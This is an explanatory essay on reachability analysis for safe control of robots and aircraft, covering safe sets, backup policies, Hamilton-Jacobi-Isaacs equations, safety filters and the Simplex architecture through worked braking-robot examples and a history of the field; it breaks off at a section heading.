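# Reachability analysis for safe control: keeping a safe region within reach of a conservative policy

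## What it means to keep a safe region within reach

Reachability analysis is a part of control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems that change over time. It works out which conditions a system can get into, and which it can no longer avoid, given how the system moves and how strong its controls are. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists applications of the method including automatic aircraft landing, in-flight refuelling and robot motion planning.

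One use is to supervise a controller that nobody fully trusts, such as a program still learning its task. The designer picks a cautious, well-understood manoeuvre, such as braking, and a region where the machine can stay safe, such as standing still in a clear spot. The controller may act freely as long as the manoeuvre could still bring the machine to that region. A simpler rule that forbade only immediately harmful actions would often intervene too late. An action can break no rule now and still make a later catastrophe unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

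### A robot, a wall and a brake

A robot drives straight at a wide wall, and crossing a line on the floor just short of the wall counts as a failure. The robot's brakes can slow it by 5 m/s², so full braking from speed v stops it within v²/(2·5) metres. It can stop in time only if its distance d from the line is at least that long. The robot needs 2.5 m at 5 m/s and 10 m at 10 m/s, and the stop from 10 m/s takes two seconds.

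The state is the model's description of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, here the two numbers d and v. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The conservative policy here is "brake fully until stopped, then stay put"; papers also call such a policy a backup, fallback, recovery or safety policy. The failure set contains the states that must never occur, here every state with the robot over the line. The safe region is a known set of states where the system can stay without failing, here every state with the robot stopped on the near side of the line.

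Braking is a popular conservative policy, with standing still as its safe region. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) notes that a decelerating sequence leads many robots to a known region of this kind. For a flying machine, the region may be zero altitude at zero speed, as in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out that finding some safe region is rarely hard, since a robot in a static environment can avoid collisions forever by never moving. The harder task is finding a safe set large enough for the robot to be useful. Their example also depends on the environment being static, because a moving obstacle can hit a stationary robot.

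When the robot is 8 m from the line and moving toward it at 10 m/s, it has not hit anything yet, but it needs 10 m to stop. Even if it brakes as hard as it can from this instant, it will cross the line about 1.1 seconds later, still moving at about 4.5 m/s. The safe set excludes such states because it contains only those from which the robot can still avoid failure, which are the states with d at least v²/10. Some papers, however, use "safe set" to mean everything outside the failure set, including this state.

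The lost states form a backward reachable set, which in general is the set of states from which a system can reach a given target, or from which an opponent can force it there. When the target is the failure set and the robot tries to stay out, this set contains the failure set and every state that leads into it whatever the robot does. Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, distinguishes whether a system is safe under every possible input from whether some input keeps it safe. At 12 m and 10 m/s the robot is not safe under every input, since a controller could keep accelerating, but braking would still keep it safe. Supervision by a conservative policy requires only that some input keeps the robot safe. Mitchell proves that computing backwards from the failure set, and counting every moment up to the time limit, always determines this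 correctly. Counting only the final moment can miss a failure, because a trajectory may enter the failure set and leave it before then.

The safety value V of a state is the largest margin that the controller, starting from that state, can guarantee at the moment the system comes closest to failure. For the robot driving at the wall, V = d − v²/10. At 12 m and 10 m/s, V is 2 because the robot stops 2 m short of the line under full braking. At 8 m and the same speed, V is −2 because the robot would stop 2 m past the line if the wall were not there. V is zero or more where the robot can avoid failure and negative where it cannot. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states this rule for systems in general.

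Under full braking V does not change, because the robot uses up distance at v metres per second and its braking distance shortens at the same rate. A robot that starts with V at zero or above can therefore keep it there. This makes the safe set controlled invariant, meaning that some policy can keep the system inside it for ever. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the general test that at every point of the boundary, some available action must move the state along the boundary or back inside. When the moving robot is on the boundary, only full braking passes this test, because anything gentler would take it out of the safe set.

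So far the brakes have always worked as the designer expected. Suppose instead that damp patches on the floor can reduce braking by up to 1 m/s². That loss is a disturbance, meaning any input that the controller does not choose and that the model assumes to lie within stated bounds. Hsu and colleagues count wind, motor wear and errors in the model itself as disturbances. Another agent's decisions can also be a disturbance. Bansal and colleagues, for example, treat one of two aircraft as the controlled one and the steering of the other as the disturbance. A guarantee is robust if it holds against every disturbance within the bounds. With at least 4 m/s² of braking assured, the robot at 10 m/s needs 12.5 m to stop instead of 10 m. If the floor is icy and the brakes provide only 2 m/s², the guarantee no longer holds. Hsu and colleagues stress that such guarantees have always stated the conditions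 under which one class of failure will not happen. They think critics who take them as promises of absolute safety have misread them.

### Three requirements that sound alike

The simplest safety requirement is that the robot stays out of the failure set at all future times. A robot can satisfy this without being able to stop. For example, a robot with broken brakes satisfies it if it can steer around a ring-shaped corridor forever without touching the sides.

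Staying able to reach a safe region is a stricter requirement than never failing. The robot in the ring has never failed, but it cannot come to rest, so if the safe region is standing still, it violates the stricter requirement at every moment. This requirement is popular because a computer can check it. A computer can't simulate an endless future, but it can easily simulate two seconds of braking from 10 m/s. If the robot ends up somewhere it can safely stay, nothing after that needs to be simulated.

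Staying able to return to the starting state is a separate requirement. If the robot has no reverse gear and stops 1 m from the wall, it has not failed and is in its safe region, but it can never return to its starting state. Conversely, a robot with a reverse gear could enter the failure set by gently bumping the wall, then back away to where it began. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) study this return requirement in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, and compare it to the caution of skiers who avoid a slope into a valley with no lift. In their definition, someone recalls the agent at an unknown time, and the agent's behaviour is safe if a return policy would then bring it back with at least a probability the user sets, say 0.8.

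When safety means returning with a required probability, "safe" describes a policy rather than a single action. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe policy take the same action in the same state, so the action itself cannot be labeled safe or unsafe. Safety also depends on how often the agent visits that state. This problem does not arise for the braking robot, because its guarantee is all-or-nothing under the stated bounds and can be checked from d and v alone.

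### What one named policy can certify

For a wide wall and a robot that can only speed up or slow down, no policy does better than full braking, so braking can save the robot from every state that any policy can. This is specific to the example. If the obstacle were a post that the robot could miss by moving only 1 m sideways, and the robot could also accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it would need 0.63 seconds to move aside. At 10 m/s, it would travel 6.3 m forward in that time. From 8 m away at that speed, braking fails but swerving works, provided there is open floor behind the post where the robot can stop afterwards.

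The largest safe set holds every state from which some policy, known or unknown, avoids failure forever. Wang and colleagues explain that computing the safety value over all possible controls yields exactly this set, because a negative value then means that no control signal prevents failure. The set that a given policy certifies is usually smaller. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the states from which that policy brings the system to the safe region within a fixed time limit, without a failure on the way. If the time limit is one second, braking can certify no speed above 5 m/s, however far away the wall is. If it is zero, the certified set is just the safe region. Whatever the time limit, this smaller set is also controlled invariant, provided the policy can keep the system in the safe region once it arrives.

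In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a point robot heading past a round obstacle at 2 m/s, with acceleration limited to 0.5 m/s² along each axis. They computed the largest safe set and compared it with the states that three simple manoeuvres could certify: stopping, swerving one way and swerving the other. Each manoeuvre certified only part of the safe set, and exchanging one for another gained some states and lost others. They therefore propose testing several manoeuvres and accepting a state if any of them works.

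A named policy has a further drawback, which the review by Kim, Menon and colleagues calls "safety evaluation on backup". The check covers only the manoeuvre the robot would make in an emergency, regardless of what it intends to do. If a robot 8 m from the post planned to swerve, the check would reject the plan because braking could not prevent a collision. The certified set is conservative, so in a correct model this delays the robot but never causes a collision. Designers accept the delay because computing the largest set is infeasible for many machines, while simulating one manoeuvre takes little computation.

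### Wrapping an arbitrary controller

A safety filter uses the certified set to supervise an agent. It passes the agent's chosen action when the action is safe and otherwise replaces or corrects it. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into a fallback policy, a monitor that checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, and a scheme for intervening when it does not.

Suppose the robot's controller issues a command ten times a second. At 12 m from the line and 10 m/s, it commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². The monitor calculates that after a tenth of a second the robot would be 10.99 m away at 10.2 m/s and would need 10.40 m to stop, so the filter allows the command. If the controller then repeats the command, the robot would end up 9.96 m away at 10.4 m/s and would need 10.82 m to stop, so the filter overrides the command and brakes. The robot stops about 0.6 m short of the line. The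 filter uses no information about the controller's goal or how the controller works.

Hsu and colleagues prove that the best policy under an ideal filter, built on the largest safe set, would perform the task as well as the best safe policy without a filter, because the filter would block only actions that leave the set. One team could then design the task controller without considering safety, while another built the filter without knowing the task. This is attractive for learning agents, whose early behaviour is close to random. Real filters fall short of this ideal. Switching between the controller and the brakes can make a robot jerk back and forth at the boundary, so some filters instead choose the permitted action closest to the controller's proposed action. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the arrangement works only if the checker has valid constraints and finishes in time. A robot moving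 at 10 m/s travels 2 m during a 0.2-second delay in the check.

### Constraint and penalty

The filter treats safety as a constraint, which means it forbids some actions outright. The usual alternative in machine learning is a penalty, an amount subtracted from the agent's reward. If the robot loses 50 points for crossing the line and earns 60 for delivering a parcel on time, it will cross the line when that is the only way to be on time. A constraint would forbid the crossing no matter how much the parcel was worth.

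Raising the penalty does not always repair this. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small case in which no penalty weight works. The problem is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.6. The answer is x ≈ 0.64, where cos x is 0.8. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c·sin x for some fixed weight c. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is 0 and the whole allowance goes unused. No weight gives the right answer because the penalised curve bulges upwards, so its lowest points are always at the ends. Ramirez and colleagues also worry about accountability, since lowering a penalty weight relaxes a requirement but looks like routine tuning.

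Hsu and colleagues grant that penalties suit soft preferences, but there is a good argument for penalties in some safety problems too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, consider an agent whose task is to make an omelette. A constraint against doing anything irreversible would stop it from breaking the eggs. A penalty can be large enough to deter the agent from smashing a vase for a small gain and small enough to let it cook. The two groups disagree partly because they have different problems in mind. Hsu and colleagues are concerned with failures such as drone crashes, where the designer knows exactly what must never happen, while Krakovna and colleagues want an agent to avoid damage that nobody listed in advance.

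A constraint and a penalty also differ when the safe set shrinks, because the constraint takes options away from the agent and the penalty lowers its score. In the braking example the set never shrinks, because the wall and the floor stay the same. But if a pipe burst and spread oil across the floor, braking could drop from 5 m/s² to 4. A robot 11 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s would have had a metre to spare before the spill, and would be 1.5 m short after it, without having done anything differently. The designer could have treated oil as a disturbance from the start, but then the robot would have had to stay below 9.4 m/s at that distance, instead of 10.5, whether or not a pipe ever burst. Other agents can also shrink the safe set, and Krakovna and colleagues objected in 2018 that methods which require a reachable safe region would penalize the agent for what others did. This leaves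 open what the rule should do when something other than the robot moves the boundary.

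## Up to 2005: Safe sets computed as games against a worst-case opponent

A designer who cannot predict what other vehicles, the weather or the floor will do can assume the worst and look for a robust safe set. The mathematics for finding one began in missile research around 1950, and by 2005 anyone could download software that used it.

### From missile pursuit to viability

In 1948 the mathematician Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, which then worked largely on military problems for the US Air Force. His colleagues were proposing steering rules for a missile chasing an aircraft, and for each rule someone could think of an evasive move that defeated it. According to MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, a biography published by the University of St Andrews, he realised that finding the best pursuit also required considering the best evasion. He called such problems differential games,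 because two opposing players steer a system that obeys differential equations. In one of his examples, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty car park.

According to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, Isaacs sketched the basic ideas of differential games in a RAND paper of November 1951. Other mathematicians told him the work was too hard or not rigorous, a journal rejected it, and the theory stayed in internal RAND papers until his book appeared in 1965.

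Isaacs distinguished games of degree, where the players contest a quantity such as the time until capture, from games of kind, where they contest only whether capture happens. A game of kind divides the states into those from which the pursuer can force a capture and those from which the evader can escape. If "capture" means a failure such as a collision, the evader's states are the safe set. Isaacs looked for the surface between the two regions. Each player can stop the system from crossing this surface in one direction. Cardaliaguet (1994), in *A Differential Game With One Target and Two Players*, points out that the surface is generally not smooth, and that Isaacs's methods fail when it isn't.

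Viability theory also led to the same set. Jean-Pierre Aubin and others developed the theory from 1976 onwards to study biological and social systems that survive only within certain limits. In 1985 Aubin introduced its central object, the viability kernel, which is the largest set of states from which a system can stay within given constraints forever. If the constraint is to stay out of the failure set, the kernel is the largest safe set.

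Cardaliaguet added an opponent to the boundary test for a controlled invariant set. One player, Ursula, tries to steer the system into a target, and the other, Victor, tries to keep it out. From every state outside the target, exactly one of them can win. The states from which Victor can win form the largest closed set where, at every point on the boundary, he can answer any move by Ursula with one that keeps the state in the set.

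*Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target* (Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1994) showed how to compute Victor's set without working out any trajectories. One version of the method divides time into steps and starts with every state outside the target. It deletes the states where Ursula has a move that leaves Victor no way to land in the remaining set, then repeats the deletion on what is left.

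In the example of the robot driving at a wall, suppose that Victor brakes at 5 m/s², there is no Ursula, and each step lasts one second. At 10 m/s, the first pass deletes all distances below 7.5 m, because the robot covers that much in a second of full braking. The second pass deletes distances below 10 m, because after that second the robot would still be moving at 5 m/s, with less than the 2.5 m it needs to stop. Later passes delete nothing more at this speed, because 10 m is the stopping distance.

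A computer can only do this on a finite grid of states, and the resulting error can make the computed safe set too large. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm as approaching the kernel from outside, so its answer generally includes some states that do not belong, though their proportion shrinks as the grid gets finer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) also warns that such algorithms may classify unsafe states as safe, and offers a method that errs on the side of caution at any grid resolution.

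### The equation, term by term

In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) computed a margin for every state instead of only classifying it as safe or unsafe. The players compete over how close the system comes to failure, and the sign of the result determines whether it fails. Bansal and colleagues describe this as solving a game of kind through a game of degree.

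The state x changes at a rate f(x, a, b), where a is the controller's input and b is the opponent's, each within fixed bounds. The target set is the failure set. The function g(x) gives the current margin, positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. With a time limit τ, the backward reachable set contains only the states from which the opponent can force a failure within τ.

Let the game end at time 0 and start at an earlier, negative time t. V(x, t) is then the safety value for a game that starts from x at time t: the largest margin that the controller can guarantee to keep throughout. Mitchell and colleagues obtain V by solving

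∂V/∂t + min[0, H(x, ∇V)] = 0, with V(x, 0) = g(x),

where

H(x, p) = max over a of (min over b of p · f(x, a, b)).

This is a Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, and its terms have the following meanings:

- V(x, 0) = g(x) sets the starting point. With no time left to play, the guaranteed margin is the present margin.
- ∇V, which takes the place of p, lists how steeply V changes with each state variable.
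- p · f multiplies each of those slopes by the speed at which its variable is changing and adds up the results. The sum is the rate at which V changes as the system moves.
- The maximum and minimum express the contest. The controller picks a to make that rate as high as possible, and the opponent picks b to make it as low as possible. H, the Hamiltonian, is the resulting rate.
- ∂V/∂t is the change in V as the starting time changes. The computation runs backwards from time 0, so where H is negative, V falls as the game gets longer.
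- min[0, H] leaves V unchanged wherever H is positive.

For the braking robot, the state is the distance d and the speed v, and g is d. At first V depends only on d, so H is −v. In a game of τ seconds, an extra 1 m/s of speed carries the robot τ metres further, so the slope of V with respect to speed is −τ. Full braking therefore adds 5τ to H, giving H = −v + 5τ. At 10 m/s, H reaches zero after two seconds, by which time V has fallen from d to d − 10. For a robot starting 8 m from the line, V is 0.5 in a one-second game and −2 in a two-second game, consistent with the earlier finding that it crosses the line after about 1.1 seconds.

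On a damp floor, the opponent can reduce the braking by up to 1 m/s². The full reduction subtracts τ from the rate, so H = −v + 4τ. V now falls for 2.5 seconds and ends at d − 12.5, where 12.5 m is the longer stopping distance on the damp floor.

V can have kinks where its slopes are undefined, for instance where the best response switches from swerving left to swerving right. Mitchell and colleagues therefore use the viscosity solution, a generalised solution that is continuous and unique despite the kinks. They prove that its sign gives the backward reachable set exactly.

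### Why the opponent may freeze the game

Suppose the dry-floor robot's motor can keep pushing backwards after the robot has stopped. Starting 8 m from the line at 10 m/s, the robot would cross the line, reverse, and be back at 8 m after four seconds. A game scored only at its final moment would give it a margin of 8 m, even though it had failed by crossing the line.

Mitchell and colleagues close this loophole by giving the opponent an extra input between 0 and 1 that multiplies f. The system moves normally at 1 and stands still at 0. Once the robot is over the line, the opponent can freeze it there until time runs out. The opponent's best choice is 1 when H is negative and 0 when H is positive, which produces min[0, H]. Freezing cannot add a false collision, because a slowed or frozen trajectory only visits states that the ordinary trajectory also visits. Mitchell and Tomlin (2002) note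 in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections* that freezing also ensures that a state once labelled unsafe stays unsafe as the time limit grows.

Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, reused the freezing input for a controller that must reach a target by a deadline while avoiding obstacles. In their game the controller chooses this input, so reaching the target early counts as success.

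Their value also has the opposite sign, so the controller succeeds from states where it is zero or less. From here on, V keeps the sign used so far, with zero or more meaning safe. Mitchell and colleagues, however, put states where V is exactly zero in the reachable set, because their target includes its own edge. If touching the edge does not count as failure, those states are safe.

### Why the opponent sees the controller's move

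The result of a game can depend on what each player knows. Mitchell and colleagues let the opponent see the controller's current input before choosing its own, but not the controller's future inputs. Cardaliaguet describes a player with this advantage as having a spy. Formally, the opponent uses a nonanticipative strategy, which means that if two of the controller's input signals are identical up to some moment, the opponent must respond identically to both up to that moment.

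Real controllers usually react to the state alone, and Mitchell and colleagues say that a game in which both sides do so would be a better model, but it is harder to turn into an equation. Their game also lets the opponent see the controller's input. This can only lower V, so their method labels unsafe every state that is unsafe in the state-only game. They make every such choice in the opponent's favor because they would rather label too many states unsafe than too few.

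Bansal and colleagues explain that it makes sense to treat wind or model error as an opponent that reacts to the controller. Real wind does not react, but one of the winds within the bounds happens to be the worst for whatever the controller does.

In many systems the advantage makes no difference. Mitchell (2004) notes in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* that the order of play is irrelevant when f splits into one part that depends only on a and another that depends only on b. The order matters when the inputs interact. For example, if each player could choose only 1 or −1 and the margin changed at the rate a times b, whoever chose second would always win.

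### Two identical vehicles

To check their program, Mitchell and colleagues needed a game with a known answer. They chose one in which two identical vehicles move in a plane at constant speed, and each can steer only by changing its turn rate. The pursuer wants to get within a set distance of the evader. Each vehicle has a position and a heading, so the pair has six state variables, but a collision depends only on where the vehicles are relative to each other. Placing the evader at the origin, facing along the first axis, leaves three variables: the pursuer's position (x₁, x₂) and its relative heading x₃. They change as follows:

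dx₁/dt = −v + v cos x₃ + a x₂

dx₂/dt = v sin x₃ − a x₁

dx₃/dt = b − a

The −v appears because the evader's own motion brings everything ahead closer. The terms with cos x₃ and sin x₃ are the pursuer's motion, and the terms a x₂ and −a x₁ appear because the whole picture rotates when the evader turns. Both speeds are 5, the collision distance is 5, and the turn rates a and b lie between −1 and 1. The present margin is g = √(x₁² + x₂²) − 5. Putting the equations into the definition of H gives

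H = −p₁v + p₁v cos x₃ + p₂v sin x₃ + |p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − |p₃|.

The evader's best turn contributes the first absolute value, and the pursuer's best turn subtracts the second. Each player therefore turns as hard as possible in one direction or the other, except where turning does not affect the rate.

The unsafe set starts as the collision zone and grows until the time limit reaches about 2.6. After that it stays the same, so a pursuer that cannot force a collision by then cannot force one later. Mitchell and Tomlin describe the set as largest when the vehicles face in opposite directions. When they face the same way, it is no larger than the collision circle, because the evader can copy the pursuer's every turn and keep the distance between them constant.

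Game theorists had already solved this game analytically, and Mitchell adapted the solution to put the evader at the origin. That gave about 240,000 points known to lie exactly on the boundary of the unsafe set, where the computed V should be zero. The average error was less than 3% of the width of a grid cell. The error can be smaller than a cell because V is continuous. If V is 0.3 at one grid point and −0.1 at the next, the boundary lies about three quarters of the way from the first to the second.

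The largest errors were about one grid cell wide and occurred along the sharp edge at the front of the set. In Mitchell's figures, the largest error fell from 0.45 to 0.21 as the grid went from 50 to 159 points per axis, with a collision distance of 5. A cruder numerical scheme was much less accurate, with an average error of nearly a full cell.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that the error can have either sign. Their theorem covers the exact solution, but the program computes an approximation that is designed to be as accurate as possible and is not guaranteed to err towards caution. A designer who relies on the computed set therefore needs to add a margin, for example by treating small positive values of V as unsafe.

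The same V also provides a controller. Mitchell and Tomlin allow any action while the state is inside the safe set and require the maximising action a on its boundary. In practice they tighten the limits on the action gradually near the boundary to avoid abrupt switching.

### Aircraft over northern California

Mitchell and colleagues then applied the two-vehicle model to air traffic, where controllers must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart. They took flight data from the Oakland centre, which handles northern California and Nevada, and computed unsafe sets in advance for a range of realistic speeds and turn rates. For each pair of aircraft with potentially conflicting paths, they ran two games, with each aircraft as the evader in one and the pursuer in the other. They counted a conflict if either aircraft was inside the other's unsafe set.

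One conflict was between a flight from Philadelphia descending to San Francisco and a flight passing through from Anchorage to Los Angeles. The air traffic controller resolved it by sending the Philadelphia flight down to 24,000 feet. Across about 1,600 cases, the method caught all potential conflicts and raised three false alarms.

Three false alarms is surprisingly few, given that the method assumed the pilots were trying to hit each other and neither was. Aircraft at high altitude probably have enough room that the assumption causes few false alarms. The result may not carry over to a busy street, where people pass each other every few seconds, close enough for a determined attacker to cause a collision.

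### One hostile input for everything

In the preface to his 1965 book, reprinted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, Isaacs treats two aircraft avoiding a collision as partners rather than opponents. He writes that the same mathematics applies, with "maximax" in place of minimax. In the two-vehicle game, this only changes −|p₃| to +|p₃|, because the other vehicle now also turns to increase the margin.

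That sign matters a good deal when two vehicles head straight at each other. If both turn right as hard as they can, they stay at least 5 apart as long as they start at least 11.2 apart. But a hostile vehicle that mirrors each of the evader's turns can force a collision from any distance up to 15. The same state, with the vehicles 13 apart, is therefore safe if the other vehicle cooperates and unsafe if it attacks.

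Treating the other pilot as hostile has the great advantage of requiring no knowledge of their intentions. Mitchell and Tomlin also use the same input to represent other kinds of disturbance, and Margellos and Lygeros treat the wind as the opponent in a different air-traffic problem.

Mitchell and colleagues call this treatment "robust, if potentially pessimistic". They are most concerned about unknown quantities that are constant or change slowly. For example, a robot's brakes may be consistently 10% weaker than the designer thinks, but the game lets the opponent change their strength from one instant to the next, always to the robot's disadvantage. Later researchers reduced the pessimism by learning the disturbance bounds from data, or by limiting the behavior a robot must expect from other people.

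Putting everything into one input also means that nobody can tell from V what caused a loss of margin. Once the unsafe set has stopped growing, H is never negative, so a controller that always takes the maximising action loses no margin, whatever the opponent does within its bounds. V can fall only if the controller takes a different action and the opponent takes advantage of it. When an evader flies straight on and a pursuer turns towards it, both contribute to the fall in V, and the calculation does not separate their contributions. A gust or a wrong figure for engine power could produce the same fall, and a safety filter that monitored V would respond in the same way.

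In this framework, the controller therefore gives up in advance every state from which other agents could force a failure, even if they never try to. As long as they stay within the assumed bounds, nothing they do can push a properly controlled system out of its safe set. Once they exceed the bounds, the designer has to compute a new and usually smaller set.

### The cost of each extra variable

The program stores V at every point of a grid covering the state space, so its memory use grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable and 8 bytes per value, one copy of V takes 8 megabytes for three variables, 800 megabytes for four, 80 gigabytes for five and 8 terabytes for six. Computing time grows even faster, because a finer grid also requires shorter time steps. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could study systems with up to three variables interactively,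 while systems with four or five were slow but feasible with enough memory.

This limit is severe with several agents. Two vehicles need three variables in relative coordinates, and a third vehicle brings the number to six.

Mitchell and Tomlin had already tried to avoid the problem by computing several low-dimensional sets instead of one large one. In each computation, they let the opponent choose the missing variables freely. They expected each set to contain every unsafe state, along with some safe ones, so the overlap of the sets would still be a cautious estimate. This method takes much less computation but is more pessimistic, because the opponent also controls parts of the system that the designer understands.

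Faster computers have raised the limit only a little. *OptimizedDP* (2022) reports that solvers running on graphics processors are fast for small and medium-sized problems but run out of memory on larger ones. Its own code, *optimized dp*, handles up to six dimensions, which its developers think is the most a typical personal computer can manage. Even that requires a coarse grid, because 30 points per variable make 729 million points in total. *LevelSetPy* (2025) runs the same family of numerical schemes on graphics processors, which shortens the computation but doesn't change its exponential growth with the number of dimensions.

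Park and Osher (2025) compare current methods for solving Hamilton–Jacobi equations. They report that grid methods are guaranteed to converge to the correct solution as the grid is refined, but require computation that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Neural-network solvers, by their account, require computation that grows only with the square of the dimension, but have no guarantee of convergence. Park and Osher also propose a method that evaluates the solution one point at a time without a grid, and report that it is guaranteed to converge with computation that hardly depends on dimension.

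## 1998–2008: Safe sets built from one known conservative policy

Solving a game on a grid gives the largest safe set but is impractical beyond about six state variables. Between 1998 and 2008, engineers in several fields used a method that needs less computation. The designer chooses one trusted policy in advance, and a supervisor allows only actions after which that policy would still keep the system safe.

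### Why the trusted policy keeps working

Suppose a conservative policy π can keep the system in a safe region S forever, and let R be the set of states from which π brings the system to S without a failure on the way. The method depends on a short proof that π can also keep the system in R forever.

1. Start from any state in R and follow π for one time step.
2. If the system was already in S, it is still in S, because π can hold S. Every state in S also belongs to R, so the system is still in R.
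3. If the system had not yet reached S, it has moved one step along a path that leads there without a failure. The rest of the path still does so, and the new state therefore belongs to R.
4. The same argument applies to the new state and to every state after it. R contains no failures, so the system never fails.

The agent does not always have to follow π. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves that a supervisor can let an untrusted controller act whenever the next state would be in R, and switch to π otherwise. Both choices lead to a state in R, so a system that starts in R never leaves it.

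The proof also works with disturbances, provided R contains only states from which π succeeds against every disturbance within the bounds. But step 3 assumes that the rest of the path is still as safe as when the supervisor first checked it, which may no longer be true if someone pushes a trolley into the path. Any version of the method therefore has to assume something about moving obstacles.

A supervisor that checked only whether the next state is a failure would step in too late, as it would for the robot 8 m from the wall. Miller and colleagues point out that looking several steps ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because failure can become unavoidable before it comes within the supervisor's horizon. In their simulations of vehicles following a leader, safety violations were common with supervisors of this kind.

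### What braking alone gives up

If the supervisor certifies only braking, it rules out more safe distances as the robot approaches the post faster. Braking needs v²/10 metres and swerving needs about 0.63v metres. At 15 m/s, the supervisor therefore rules out every distance between 9.5 m and 22.5 m, although swerving would avoid the post from all of them. At low speeds braking is the better choice. At 4 m/s, for example, it needs 1.6 m, while swerving needs 2.5 m.

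Miller and colleagues construct an extreme case in which an untrusted controller would move a machine back and forth between two harmless states forever. The safety controller can keep the machine in the first state but would cause a failure if it took over in the second. The supervisor therefore never lets the untrusted controller act, even though that controller would never have caused a failure.

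To recover some of this lost freedom, they trained a neural network to decide when to switch, with a large penalty for failure. In most of their scenarios, the untrusted controller ran more of the time, often by more than 50%, and the network caused no safety violations. However, their safety theorem applies to the optimal switching policy, which training may only approximate.

### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

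Simplex was developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to allow a machine's control software to be changed safely without stopping the machine. Seto, Krogh and colleagues describe it in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998). In *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (1998), the same team demonstrates it on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a process that coats surfaces with thin films.

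Lui Sha, a member of the team, set out the general principle in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which Foo summarises under the same title. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, thoroughly verified one takes over when necessary. The simple controller is the conservative policy, and its designers give up performance for stability.

Sha argued for one simple fallback over several independent programs. In his model, a program works with probability e^(−C/E) over a fixed period, where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent developing it. With C = 1 and E = 10, one program works with probability 0.90. If three teams split that effort equally and the system follows the majority, each program works with probability 0.74, and the majority is right with probability 0.83 even if the programs fail independently.

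The machine also has operating constraints, such as a maximum engine speed, and the supervisor has to step in before the machine reaches one of them. Sha therefore computes a recovery region smaller than the set of states the constraints allow, using a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that never rises under the simple controller. The states where this quantity is below a certain level form the recovery region, which serves as the safe region. From any of these states, the simple controller keeps the machine inside the region and brings it to its target state.

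Suppose the simple controller tries to hold the robot 10 m short of the line. Let x be the robot's distance past that point and v its speed towards the line, and let the controller set the acceleration to −0.25x − 0.5v. The quantity 0.25x² + v² then changes at the rate −v², so it never rises. If it starts at 25 or less, x never exceeds 10, so the robot never crosses the line. The states where this quantity is at most 25 form an ellipse, and in more dimensions they would form an ellipsoid.

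This ellipse allows the robot to pass the target point at up to 5 m/s. It excludes 6 m/s, although the same controller would stop the robot from that speed about 6.6 m past the point, well short of the line. Sha's method looks for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the constraints, but even the largest can leave out many recoverable states. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* reports that a later method, which adds a reachability calculation while the system runs, more than doubled the verified region for an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller balances upright.

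In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), the supervisor checks each command at run time and rejects any that might take the system outside the region where the simple controller keeps it stable. It accepts every other command, though it often cannot tell whether a command is correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary controller can handle.

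Sha also applies the principle beyond moving machines, to a fast sorting program that nobody has verified. A simple check tests whether the output is in order, and a slow, verified program takes over if it isn't or if the fast program runs out of time. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

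Sha's group built Telelab for teaching. It let anyone upload software over the web to control a real inverted pendulum. Users could plant bugs, and Telelab would detect that control was getting worse and take over before the pendulum fell. Engineers now put the same architecture around neural networks. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) tests it on a Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, and on a small wheeled rover.

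Conventional Simplex assumes the designer knows the constraints in advance and that they do not change. That suits a pendulum or a coating process better than a robot among people. If someone parked a trolley 3 m beyond the robot's target point, the ellipse would still include states from which the simple controller would drive the robot into it. At 5 m/s, for example, the controller would need about 5.5 m to stop the robot.

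### Inevitable collision states

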